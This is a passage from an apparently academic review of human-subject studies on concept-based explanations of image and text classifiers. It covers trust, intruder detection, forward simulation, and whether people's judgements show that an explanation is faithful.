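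| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If people accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones from a model with 90% accuracy, false trust would be only about 7%.

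Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell them apart as well as the two-sided arguments did. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, 58.9% of judgements were correct with the full reasoning, against 56.7% with two-sided arguments.

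The one-sided argument comes closest to the invented Method A because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though the increase for wrong answers was under four points. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points even if the judgements are independent. The main text reports no significance tests. The best-supported difference from the group without explanations is that people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers.

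Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning. But a different language model wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so they could hardly have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached it.

These opinions were closely tied to belief in the answers. People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. Those who didn't find it helpful accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Helpful explanations may have made people too ready to accept answers, but people who already thought an answer was right may also have been more willing to call the reasoning helpful. Either way, the results are a reason not to treat trust in an explanation as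 a sign of good judgement.

A list of concepts is less fluent than a written argument and may be less persuasive. It could also include the concepts that count against the prediction, but Oikarinen and colleagues left those out of the lists their raters compared.

### Concept bottleneck models at the card table and in the clinic

Furby and colleagues tested how people use actual concept bottleneck models, which recompute their prediction when the user corrects a concept. In the blackjack study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played one game alone and 14 with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's cards.

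Half of the players had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other half had one with 81.3% accuracy, which the researchers had trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. This is close to the experiment Jacovi and colleagues propose, because the quality of the model varied while the format of the explanations stayed the same. The researchers measured trust by how often players made the move the model suggested.

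| What players saw | Agreement, accurate model | Agreement, weaker model | Best moves, accurate model | Best moves, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 79.8% | 70.4% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and concepts | 84.5% | 73.9% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Players who saw the concepts agreed more with both models. The difference in agreement between the two models grew only from 9.4 to 10.6 points, so there is little sign that the concepts helped players notice which kind of model they had. But players played better with the concepts, an improvement that was just significant (one-sided p = 0.042, with 13 players in each group). Concepts such as the card total may have helped them with the game itself.

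Agreement is a poor measure of trust here, because players can choose the move a model suggests without looking at the suggestion. When they played alone, they chose the best move 74.4% of the time. At that rate, players who ignored the suggestions would still agree with the accurate model on about 74% of moves and with the weaker one on 60–65%, provided their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. A gap of about ten points in agreement can therefore arise without any trust.

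Letting players correct concepts makes agreement still harder to interpret. Agreement was 86.7% when players had changed at least one concept and 77.1% when they had not, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign of increased trust. But they counted a move as agreement if it matched any of the model's suggestions, before, during or after the changes, so players who changed concepts had more chances to agree. When only the first suggestion is counted, agreement for these players was 76.7%, almost the same as when players changed nothing. Also, if a player adjusts the concepts until the model suggests the move the player prefers, the player has made the model agree with them. Correcting concepts did not significantly improve play.

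In the second study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each classified ten images as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. All the clinicians could see and correct its 22 clinical concepts, and some also had heatmaps.

The clinicians agreed with the model's first prediction on 81.8% of the images where they made no corrections and 65.6% of those where they made some. Furby and colleagues suggest that making corrections brought trust into line with the model's 70% accuracy, and that clinicians who made none trusted it too much. But the clinicians chose when to make corrections, and had most reason to do so when they already disagreed. An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy also doesn't prove good judgement, since a person could agree with 70% of predictions and pick the wrong ones.

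The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time and the model 70%. Even if the clinicians had ignored the model, they could have agreed with it on anywhere from 48% to 92% of the images, depending on how often both were wrong on the same ones. The clinicians said they gave its predictions little weight. Those who used corrections were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Because no group worked without the model, the study can't show whether it helped anyone.

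Corrections also had little influence on the model. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered its prediction. In most comparisons across both studies, people made the concepts more accurate, but the model's predictions usually did not improve. Furby and colleagues think the model and the people gave weight to different concepts. If so, a clinician could have reason to distrust the diagnosis even after trusting every concept on the list.

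### Why ask about trust at all

Despite these problems, researchers have reason to measure trust as well as decisions. People who distrust a good system may never use it, and a laboratory study that gives everyone the system won't reveal this. Jacovi and colleagues say disuse results when a model is more trustworthy than people believe. The players with the accurate blackjack model are an example, since they would have made the best move 98.9% of the time by following every suggestion.

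In such cases even the invented Method A has some value. Under the same assumptions as before, its users make better decisions than Method B's once the classifier is right more than about 83% of the time, because they reject fewer correct predictions. But A would raise trust in a bad classifier by just as much.

People also say they would give up some accuracy for explanations. The workers in *HIVE* stated how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk ones such as driving. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that explanations can affect which system people choose. If the explanations don't help people catch mistakes, choosing a less accurate system to get them could leave people worse off.

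Reported trust is more informative when researchers compare it across good and bad outputs. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which answer they trusted more. In each pair, one answer was better supported or more complete. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 when the same answers came with explanations. Some still preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

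The explanations in that study were truthful by design, and some gave workers an explicit warning that an answer had no traceable source. A list of concepts contains no such warning, so people have to judge from concepts like "bed" and "lamp" alone whether the classifier has made a mistake.

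## Tests with a right answer, and whether opinions predict them

Researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinced them, which has no right answer, or they can set a task that does have one and count the mistakes. For concept-based explanations, they usually ask people to find an example that doesn't belong to a concept, to name or recognise a concept, or to predict what the model will do. Only the last task involves the model's predictions.

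### Finding the intruder

In intruder detection, the researcher picks several examples that strongly activate a concept, adds one that doesn't, and asks people to find it. If three photographs show coral and one shows a bicycle, the task is easy. If the examples have nothing in common, people can only guess, so with four examples they will be right 25% of the time.

A simple model separates guessing from knowledge. Suppose people see the pattern in a share s of the questions and guess in the rest. With n examples:

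accuracy = s + (1 − s) ÷ n

With four examples, an accuracy of 70% means people saw the pattern 60% of the time, and an accuracy of 35% means they saw it 13% of the time.

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues used this test on ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns its own concepts. (They are a different team from the Sun and colleagues who built concept bottlenecks for text.) Each concept gives some words in a text more attention than others, and the classifier bases its prediction on the total attention from each concept. Training uses a language model to assess whether the concepts make sense.

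The researchers compared ECO-Concept with three other methods. Cockatiel and ConceptSHAP extract concepts from a classifier that has already been trained, while ProtoTEx is a classifier that compares texts with learned prototypes. The researchers recruited 42 people for an odd-one-out test and a set of ratings. In each test question, participants saw four texts with the relevant words highlighted and picked the one that didn't belong.

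| Texts | ECO-Concept | Cockatiel | ConceptSHAP | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Beer reviews | 75.0% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Film reviews | 90.0% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| News articles | 90.0% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| News on Twitter | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Citations in scientific papers | 70.0% | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

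Each method had 20 concepts and three people answered each question, so each percentage is based on 60 answers. ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by just one answer each on Twitter and citations. But it came first on all seven collections, which is better evidence than any one gap.

The difficulty of the test depends on where the intruder comes from. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) took the intruder from the same class as the other examples. Its method cuts images of a class into crops and looks for patterns in the activations. For "chain saw", it found the engine and the blade, but also the jeans of the person holding the saw. Participants saw five crops and looked for the one that belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts found it 70.2% of the time and lay people 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

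In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) count two tasks as tests of plausibility. In one, people looked for an intruder among five images. In the other, they saw four images of a concept and chose another that belonged with them. The researchers asked 72 people 18 questions each, half about their own image classifier, LCBM, and half about an older one, BotCL.

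People did better with LCBM's concepts, by up to 25% at finding the intruder and up to 64% at choosing the matching image. These are the largest gaps on any dataset, and the typical gap was smaller. Participants could answer "None" if they were unsure, but this counted as wrong, so they scored lower than people who guessed. Participants never saw a prediction, so the kind of plausibility tested here doesn't depend on whether an explanation justifies one.

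People can also identify the intruder while misunderstanding the concept. In one of De Santis and colleagues' sample questions, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thinks the concept is "mammals" and someone who thinks it is "pale animals" will both answer correctly, but they would disagree about whether a photograph of a black dog fits.

People who do well with a concept's clearest examples may still not understand it in an actual explanation. When LCBM correctly classified a photograph of a turtle, its concepts for reptiles and water were active, but so was one for trucks. Someone who had found every intruder image among the truck examples would still not have expected the truck concept to be active for a turtle.

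### Naming a concept and recognising it again

De Santis and colleagues also asked people to name a concept in one or two words, or to write "no pattern". There is no right answer, so the researchers measured how similar the names were. They used a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers and compared the lists. Similarity was up to 0.35 higher for LCBM's concepts than for BotCL's.

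*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combined naming with a recognition test. Its method uses a language model to suggest possible concepts for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, then finds them in the images and draws a heatmap for each. In the study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to pick the same concept from five from the same class. They also said which concepts they could recognise, and named those. The researchers compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, two earlier methods that find concepts automatically.

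| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted concept matched correctly | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The two similarity scores are more useful when compared. If everyone called every concept of a dog "fur", names for the same concept would match perfectly, but so would names for different concepts. With ACE and MCD, names for the same concept were only 0.07 and 0.08 more similar than names for different concepts. With ConEx, the difference was 0.24, so people were much better at telling its concepts apart.

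The matching scores are harder to interpret because participants could choose up to three of the five concepts, and Elisha and colleagues don't explain how they scored multiple choices. Someone who chose one concept at random would be right 20% of the time. If any answer that included the right concept counted as correct, someone who always chose three at random would be right 60% of the time, and MCD's 34.3% would be poor.

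### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation needs a control without explanations, because people can often guess the model's output from the input alone.

Sun and colleagues recruited 24 people to simulate classifiers on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation. They then saw an explanation from one of the methods, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence. The table shows the results next to the intruder scores for the same collections.

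| What people saw | Beer: intruder found | Beer: output predicted | Beer: confidence | News: intruder found | News: output predicted | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 80.8% | 4.52 | – | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 4.45 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 4.55 |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 4.13 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 4.28 | 75.0% | 78.3% | 4.23 |
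| ConceptSHAP | 48.3% | 83.3% | 4.22 | 68.3% | 78.3% | 3.80 |

People predicted the output better with every kind of explanation than without one, but the differences between the best methods were tiny. With 60 answers per method, ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on beer and two on news. If the researchers divided the 24 people evenly among four methods and two collections, each result with an explanation comes from three people.

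The control isn't ideal either. Participants read each text once before they saw the explanation, so some of the improvement may come from reading it twice. A separate group that read the texts twice without seeing an explanation would show how much.

The explanations may also have made the task too easy. They showed how much each concept contributed to the comparison between classes, so people could choose the class with the larger total. To do this, they had to read the explanation correctly, but they didn't need to understand why the concepts mattered or know what the classifier would do with another text.

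### Passing the test by guessing the right label

A person can also do well at forward simulation by ignoring the model and giving the correct label. With two classes, if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's:

score = model's accuracy × person's accuracy + model's error rate × person's error rate

If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 95%, the person will correctly predict 86% of the model's outputs without knowing anything about how it works. An explanation that makes the text easier to classify could raise this score. For example, highlighting "waited an hour" in a restaurant review helps people see that the review is negative, whether or not the classifier used the phrase.

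Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every model was right 80–90% of the time, so someone who always gave the correct label would predict the model's answer 80–90% of the time. On the news texts, people did no better than that with any method. On the beer texts, they exceeded 90% with three of the four methods, so they must have predicted some of the models' mistakes.

Researchers can prevent success by guessing if they use equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions. With two classes, the formula then gives 50% however good the person is at the task. Rajagopal and colleagues did this in their small prediction test of SelfExplain. Hase and Bansal (2020) did the same in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and they also tested people on different inputs from the ones that had been explained, so people had to apply what they had learned about the model and couldn't read the answer off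 the explanation.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a similar method from an earlier study. People studied a small set of images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. The three scenarios posed different difficulties. In one, people had to find a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves. Another used fossil leaves, which most people can't classify, so they had little chance of guessing the right label. The third was about a classifier's mistakes with two species of fox.

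The table averages the published results over three sessions and includes GradCAM heatmaps for comparison.

| Scenario | No explanation | GradCAM | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 78.6% | 86.1% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 53.7% | 47.0% | 52.2% |

People who saw CRAFT explanations learned to predict the husky classifier almost perfectly. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a high rating, because they had to apply what they had learned to new images. On the fox task, however, people who had seen any of these three kinds of explanation did worse than those who had seen none. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether concepts help, depending on which of the two tasks they tested.

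### Eight concepts or thirty-two

Most studies of concepts show a fixed number of them, but Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number in their simulation task, where people ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph. Each of the 125 crowd workers saw either concept lists of one length or, instead of concepts, ten example images for each class.

| What people saw | Concepts in the image that they found | Model output predicted | Median time per image |
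|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the three groups with concepts, the prediction is the class that scored highest from the boxes people ticked, rather than the class they chose at the end. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the boxes correctly would give the model's actual output, so accuracy would have been 100% without mistakes. Even with only eight concepts, people made enough mistakes to get about a third of the predictions wrong.

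The advantage of eight concepts over example images is 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. Each group had 25 people, and the standard deviations were 24 and 30 points. If these measure variation between people, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage is about −10 to +20 points.

With longer lists, people took more time and found a smaller share of the concepts, but their predictions hardly got worse. One possible reason is that the extra concepts had small weights, so missing one rarely changed which class had the highest score.

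In a separate part of the study, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people how many concepts they would want in an explanation. Participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model's prediction, then chose the number they preferred. Most chose 8 (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64.

These preferences don't show which length helped people most. Nobody had tried more than one length, so people chose based on the chart and what they imagined the other lengths would be like. The chart's accuracy figures also assumed that someone identified every concept, which the first part of the study had shown people don't do. Someone who chose 32 for its higher accuracy might have predicted no better with it than with 8, and would have needed more than twice as long.

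Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. The preferences and the ticking results support a limit, but the prediction results don't show what the limit should be, since accuracy was about the same at all three lengths and they didn't test 64. Finding out whether people prefer the length that works best for them would require each person to try several lengths and then choose one.

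### Whether opinions predict performance

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation for classifiers of text and tabular data. They asked people to rate the explanations and to predict the model's output. Few of the methods clearly improved people's predictions, and the researchers did not find that the ratings predicted how helpful an explanation was. None of the five was a list of named concepts of the kind discussed here.

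The lack of a relationship doesn't prove that opinions are useless, because noise can hide one. The observed correlation between two measures is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If a single rating and a single prediction each have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.2. A study would need about 190 independent pairs of ratings and predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Small studies of concepts could therefore easily miss a useful relationship.

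Newer studies of concepts offer mixed evidence on whether opinions predict test results. In the ConEx study, ConEx scored highest both on how recognisable people judged its concepts and on how well they matched them. But the recognisability judgements didn't predict the 24-point difference in matching between ACE and MCD. People were much better at matching ACE's concepts (58.5% compared with 34.3%), although they judged more of MCD's recognisable (62.3% compared with 49.5%). The difference in recognisability wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that opinions favoured the worse method.

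ECO-Concept also came first on both kinds of measure, with the best intruder scores and the highest human ratings for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. When a method is clearly better or worse than the rest, asking people for their opinions may be enough to identify it.

Confidence predicted accuracy less reliably. On beer reviews, people were most confident without an explanation, when they were least accurate. They were also more confident with ConceptSHAP than with Cockatiel, although they predicted the output less often (83.3% of the time, compared with 96.7%). On news, however, the four methods' ranking by confidence was consistent with their ranking by accuracy.

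Sun and colleagues think the lower confidence shows that the other methods' explanations are confusing and reduce trust. But people may have had good reason to be less sure. Deciding whether a beer review is favourable feels easy, but predicting the output of a classifier that gets 10–20% of the reviews wrong is harder, and odd concepts in an explanation may remind people of that.

Intruder detection predicted the simulation results better than confidence did. Intruder scores and simulation scores ranked the four methods in the same order on beer, and also on news apart from a tie. With only four methods and such small gaps, this pattern needs further testing before it can be treated as a finding.

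Another limitation of opinions is that a strong preference can accompany only a modest improvement in performance. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop that belonged to both a broad concept and one of its narrower sub-concepts, and asked which group suited it better, a question with no right answer. People chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. In the intruder test, sub-concepts raised accuracy by only 4.6 points for experts (p = 0.18) and 6.0 points for lay people (p = 0.043).

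The evidence is less encouraging when concepts are compared with other kinds of explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concepts to heatmaps and examples because concepts resemble human reasoning, but their own participants predicted the model's output little better with concepts than with examples. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used a harder test in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They trained a classifier on computer-generated pictures of imaginary animals, so they could control which features it relied on, and asked 240 people to identify those features. People did worse with concept-based explanations than when they simply compared pictures and the model's outputs.

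None of the newer concept studies reports whether people who rated an explanation highly also performed better with it. Comparing averages for three or four methods can't show this. To find out, researchers would need to collect a rating and a prediction from the same person for the same explanation, before telling them whether the prediction was right, and then check whether higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

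Predicting the model's output may also be the wrong way to test an explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, had people judge the fat content of meals with help from an AI. In a separate experiment, people only had to predict what the AI would answer. Results from the second experiment did not predict how well explanations worked when people made the decisions themselves. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict those decisions either, even when the same people gave the ratings and made the decisions.

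## Whether human judgement can show that an explanation is faithful

An explanation that people find convincing may still describe the model inaccurately. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) reports that plausibility was the most common criterion in a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that measured quality, 68 used it. Some researchers even call people's opinions of plausibility "faithfulness". In one "contribution faithfulness" task, for example, workers compared lists of concept names.

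### The argument against

The case against this inference has three premises:

1. Raters see the input, the prediction and the explanation, but not the computation that produced the prediction.
2. A classifier may rely on features that people would consider odd reasons.
3. A faithful explanation can therefore look odd, and an unfaithful one can look sensible.

It follows that a favourable judgement is evidence of faithfulness only if we assume that the classifier reasons much as people do.

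Jacovi and Goldberg defend the first premise by arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation wouldn't need one. This is true of large networks but not of every model, since anyone can check the sums in a small weighted list. But most raters don't see the model's weights or activations.

Medical imaging provides an example of the second premise. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network trained to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner that took the image. An explanation that listed a crack in the bone would look right but be false, because a faithful one would have to list the scanner, even though that would look wrong.

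Sensible but unfaithful explanations can also change how much people trust a model. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of quality or comparisons with reasons that people have marked as correct. They also rule out measures of how well people perform with the explanations. Suppose a broken explanation method highlights random words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the classifier used.

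Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, agree that choosing between two explanations doesn't test faithfulness, but they consider forward simulation a very direct measure of it, since they think people can predict the model's output accurately only if the explanation is faithful. This is too strong, because a method that listed the same stock reasons, such as "bed" and "pillow", every time the model answered "bedroom" would also let people predict the output almost perfectly, even if the model hadn't used them.

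Jin and colleagues make a similar case with a causal diagram in which the model and the explanation method together determine the explanation. The explanation's truthfulness depends on how it compares with the model, and its plausibility depends on how it compares with human reasons. They argue that truthfulness and plausibility are independent once the explanation is fixed, so plausibility can't indicate truthfulness.

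Human judgement can be evidence that an explanation is faithful if human reasons and the model have a common cause, as they often do. People and classifiers both learn what bedrooms look like from examples, and people usually label the training images. If classifiers therefore tend to use beds to recognise bedrooms, an explanation that lists "bed" is more likely to be true than one that lists "sky". The strength of this evidence depends on how often classifiers use the features people expect, and on what false explanations look like.

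### A worked example

Suppose half of a method's explanations are faithful. Raters call 80% of the faithful explanations reasonable, and 95% of the unfaithful ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an explanation is faithful after a favourable verdict is:

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40 ÷ 0.875 = 0.46

The raters' favourable verdict slightly lowered the probability that the explanation is faithful, from 0.50 to 0.46. An unfavourable verdict would have raised it to 0.80, because raters reject faithful explanations four times as often as unfaithful ones.

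These percentages are invented, but they could easily arise. Suppose the classifier uses sensible features for 80% of its predictions and odd ones for the rest, and that raters accept 95% of faithful explanations when the features are sensible and 20% when they are odd. Raters will then accept 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80% of the faithful explanations. They could accept 95% of the unfaithful ones if the method that produced them nearly always lists what people expect, whatever the classifier did.

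Raters' approval of an explanation is evidence that it is faithful if they accept a larger share of faithful explanations than of unfaithful ones. In the table, the acceptance rate is fixed at 80% for faithful explanations and varies for unfaithful ones.

| Unfaithful explanations that raters call reasonable | Probability of faithfulness after "reasonable" | After "unreasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
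| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The starting probability of 0.5 affects the size of the change but not its direction. Recruiting more raters doesn't help show that the explanation is faithful either. A hundred people can establish that a list looks reasonable, but they all judge the same list and none of them has seen the computation.

The example also shows that the argument's conclusion needs some adjustment. In the first row, it is not enough to assume that the classifier reasons as people do. Even if it always used sensible features, raters would accept 95% of both true and false explanations, so their verdict would not help tell the two apart. In the last row, a favourable verdict would still be some evidence that an explanation is true even if the classifier used odd features most of the time, because false explanations usually look bad.

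Different methods probably belong in different rows. A method that produces nearly random concepts when it fails would be near the bottom, while one that draws on a language model's list of typical features for the predicted class would be near the top, because almost any explanation it produced would sound reasonable. To find out where a method belongs, researchers would need to show raters explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

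### One network, several reasonable explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two sets of labelled images. The two lists of concepts for "bedroom" differed, but both looked sensible. The lists for some other scenes differed more.

| Prediction | Largest weights with ADE20k | Largest weights with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware store | shelf, merchandise, pallet, videos, box | rope, shelves, box, bottle, pole |
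| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |

A rater could reasonably accept either list for "hardware store" or "legislative chamber". Both lists explain the same network, and the rater would not have learned which describes it better. Both may be partly true, because each contains objects that tend to occur with the prediction in a different collection of images.

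Nearly everyone would choose the ADE20k list for "hockey arena". It may well be the better description, but raters would choose it because they know about hockey. "Dog" is a poor reason for "cornfield", and the choice of images may be why the explanation includes it, since dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with NetDissect, a method that names individual units in a network. They named 123 units with each of two image sets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 units received very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Both names could be right if a unit responds to more than one thing, but when the researchers checked the name from one image set against the other set, the match was usually too weak for NetDissect to count.

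### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation of "bathroom" that lists "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects these objects and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is likely by measuring how well a network can detect the concepts. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of an ordinary image network, then compared its average precision with the scene classifier's average precision for each class. A concept classifier's average precision is high if it ranks the images that contain the concept near the top. The researchers adjusted the measure so that every concept counted as equally rare.

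The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. In the "bedroom" explanation, 33 of the 37 concepts were harder to learn than "bedroom" itself. The other four were bed, sky, wall and ceiling.

They also looked at ten scenes explained by IBD, a method that breaks a prediction down into a weighted sum of concepts plus a remainder. For every scene, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

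For "art gallery", human raters would prefer the concepts "painting" and "sculpture", which the network is less likely to have detected. The scene scored 27.4%, while "painting" scored 10.5% and "sculpture" 0.7%. Of the five concepts, only "binder" was easier to learn than the scene.

These figures don't prove that the explanations are false. The concept detectors were simple linear classifiers added to a general-purpose network, while the scores for scenes came from a network trained on scenes. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried activations from a scene-trained network and found no significant difference. The adjustment for rarity also greatly lowers the scores. For example, a detector might find 80% of toilets and wrongly report one in 5% of images without toilets. Its reports would be right 64% of the time if one image in ten contained a toilet, but only 4% of the time if one in 365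 did. A network could still get some use from such a detector.

The results more strongly challenge the simple account that the network first recognises the objects and then works out the scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. Raters can't check learnability from a list of names.

### Measuring faithfulness without raters

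In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested whether explanations reproduce the model's scores. Their measure, SURF, applies to methods that discover concepts automatically. For each class, it adds up the concepts' contributions, weighted by importance, and compares the total with the model's score. One version converts both sets of scores to probabilities and calculates half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The result is 0 if the probabilities match exactly and close to 1 if they hardly overlap.

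The researchers first tested the measure, SURF. They made a perfect explanation from the weights of the model's last layer, then replaced its importances with random numbers, and finally made the concepts random as well. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. An older measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances because it didn't use importances. Another gave the fully random explanation a much better score than the perfect one.

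Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class.

| Method | SURF error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's error is about the same as a fully random explanation's. Yet in the earlier study with people, CRAFT helped participants learn to predict a husky classifier's outputs almost perfectly. MCD, whose concepts people often failed to recognise when they saw them again, had a much lower error than CRAFT. These results come from different networks and tasks, so they only weakly suggest that people's success with a method's concepts may not indicate how faithful its explanations are.

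They also depend on a strict definition. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the prediction is to each concept, so there is little reason to expect them to add up to the model's scores. Its explanations still led to the model's top class for 90.6% of the images, compared with 1.3% for fully random ones. An explanation can apparently identify the right class but be badly wrong about the amounts, and someone who sees only concept names or pictures couldn't detect this.

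Kumar and Ahuja describe many of the unfaithful explanations as visually compelling, but they didn't ask anyone to rate them. SURF also applies only to the last layer of a network, so a perfect score would not show how the earlier layers detect the concepts. However, researchers could obtain the percentages missing from the Bayesian example by showing raters Kumar and Ahuja's perfect and randomised explanations and measuring how often the raters call each kind reasonable.

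### Whether people notice a planted cue

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on images in which one class always carried an irrelevant cue, so that they would know what the classifiers relied on. The cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. This switched more than 85% of the "spurious" models' predictions to the class with the cue, compared with fewer than 10% of the normal models' predictions.

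They then asked 200 people to assess a classifier of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, influential training images or TCAV scores for concepts. They then rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers.

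| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants conclusively rejected the spurious model only when they were given both a warning and TCAV explanations. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores were less enthusiastic about the spurious model than about the normal one. But a median of 3 is neutral, and a developer might still release a model with that rating.

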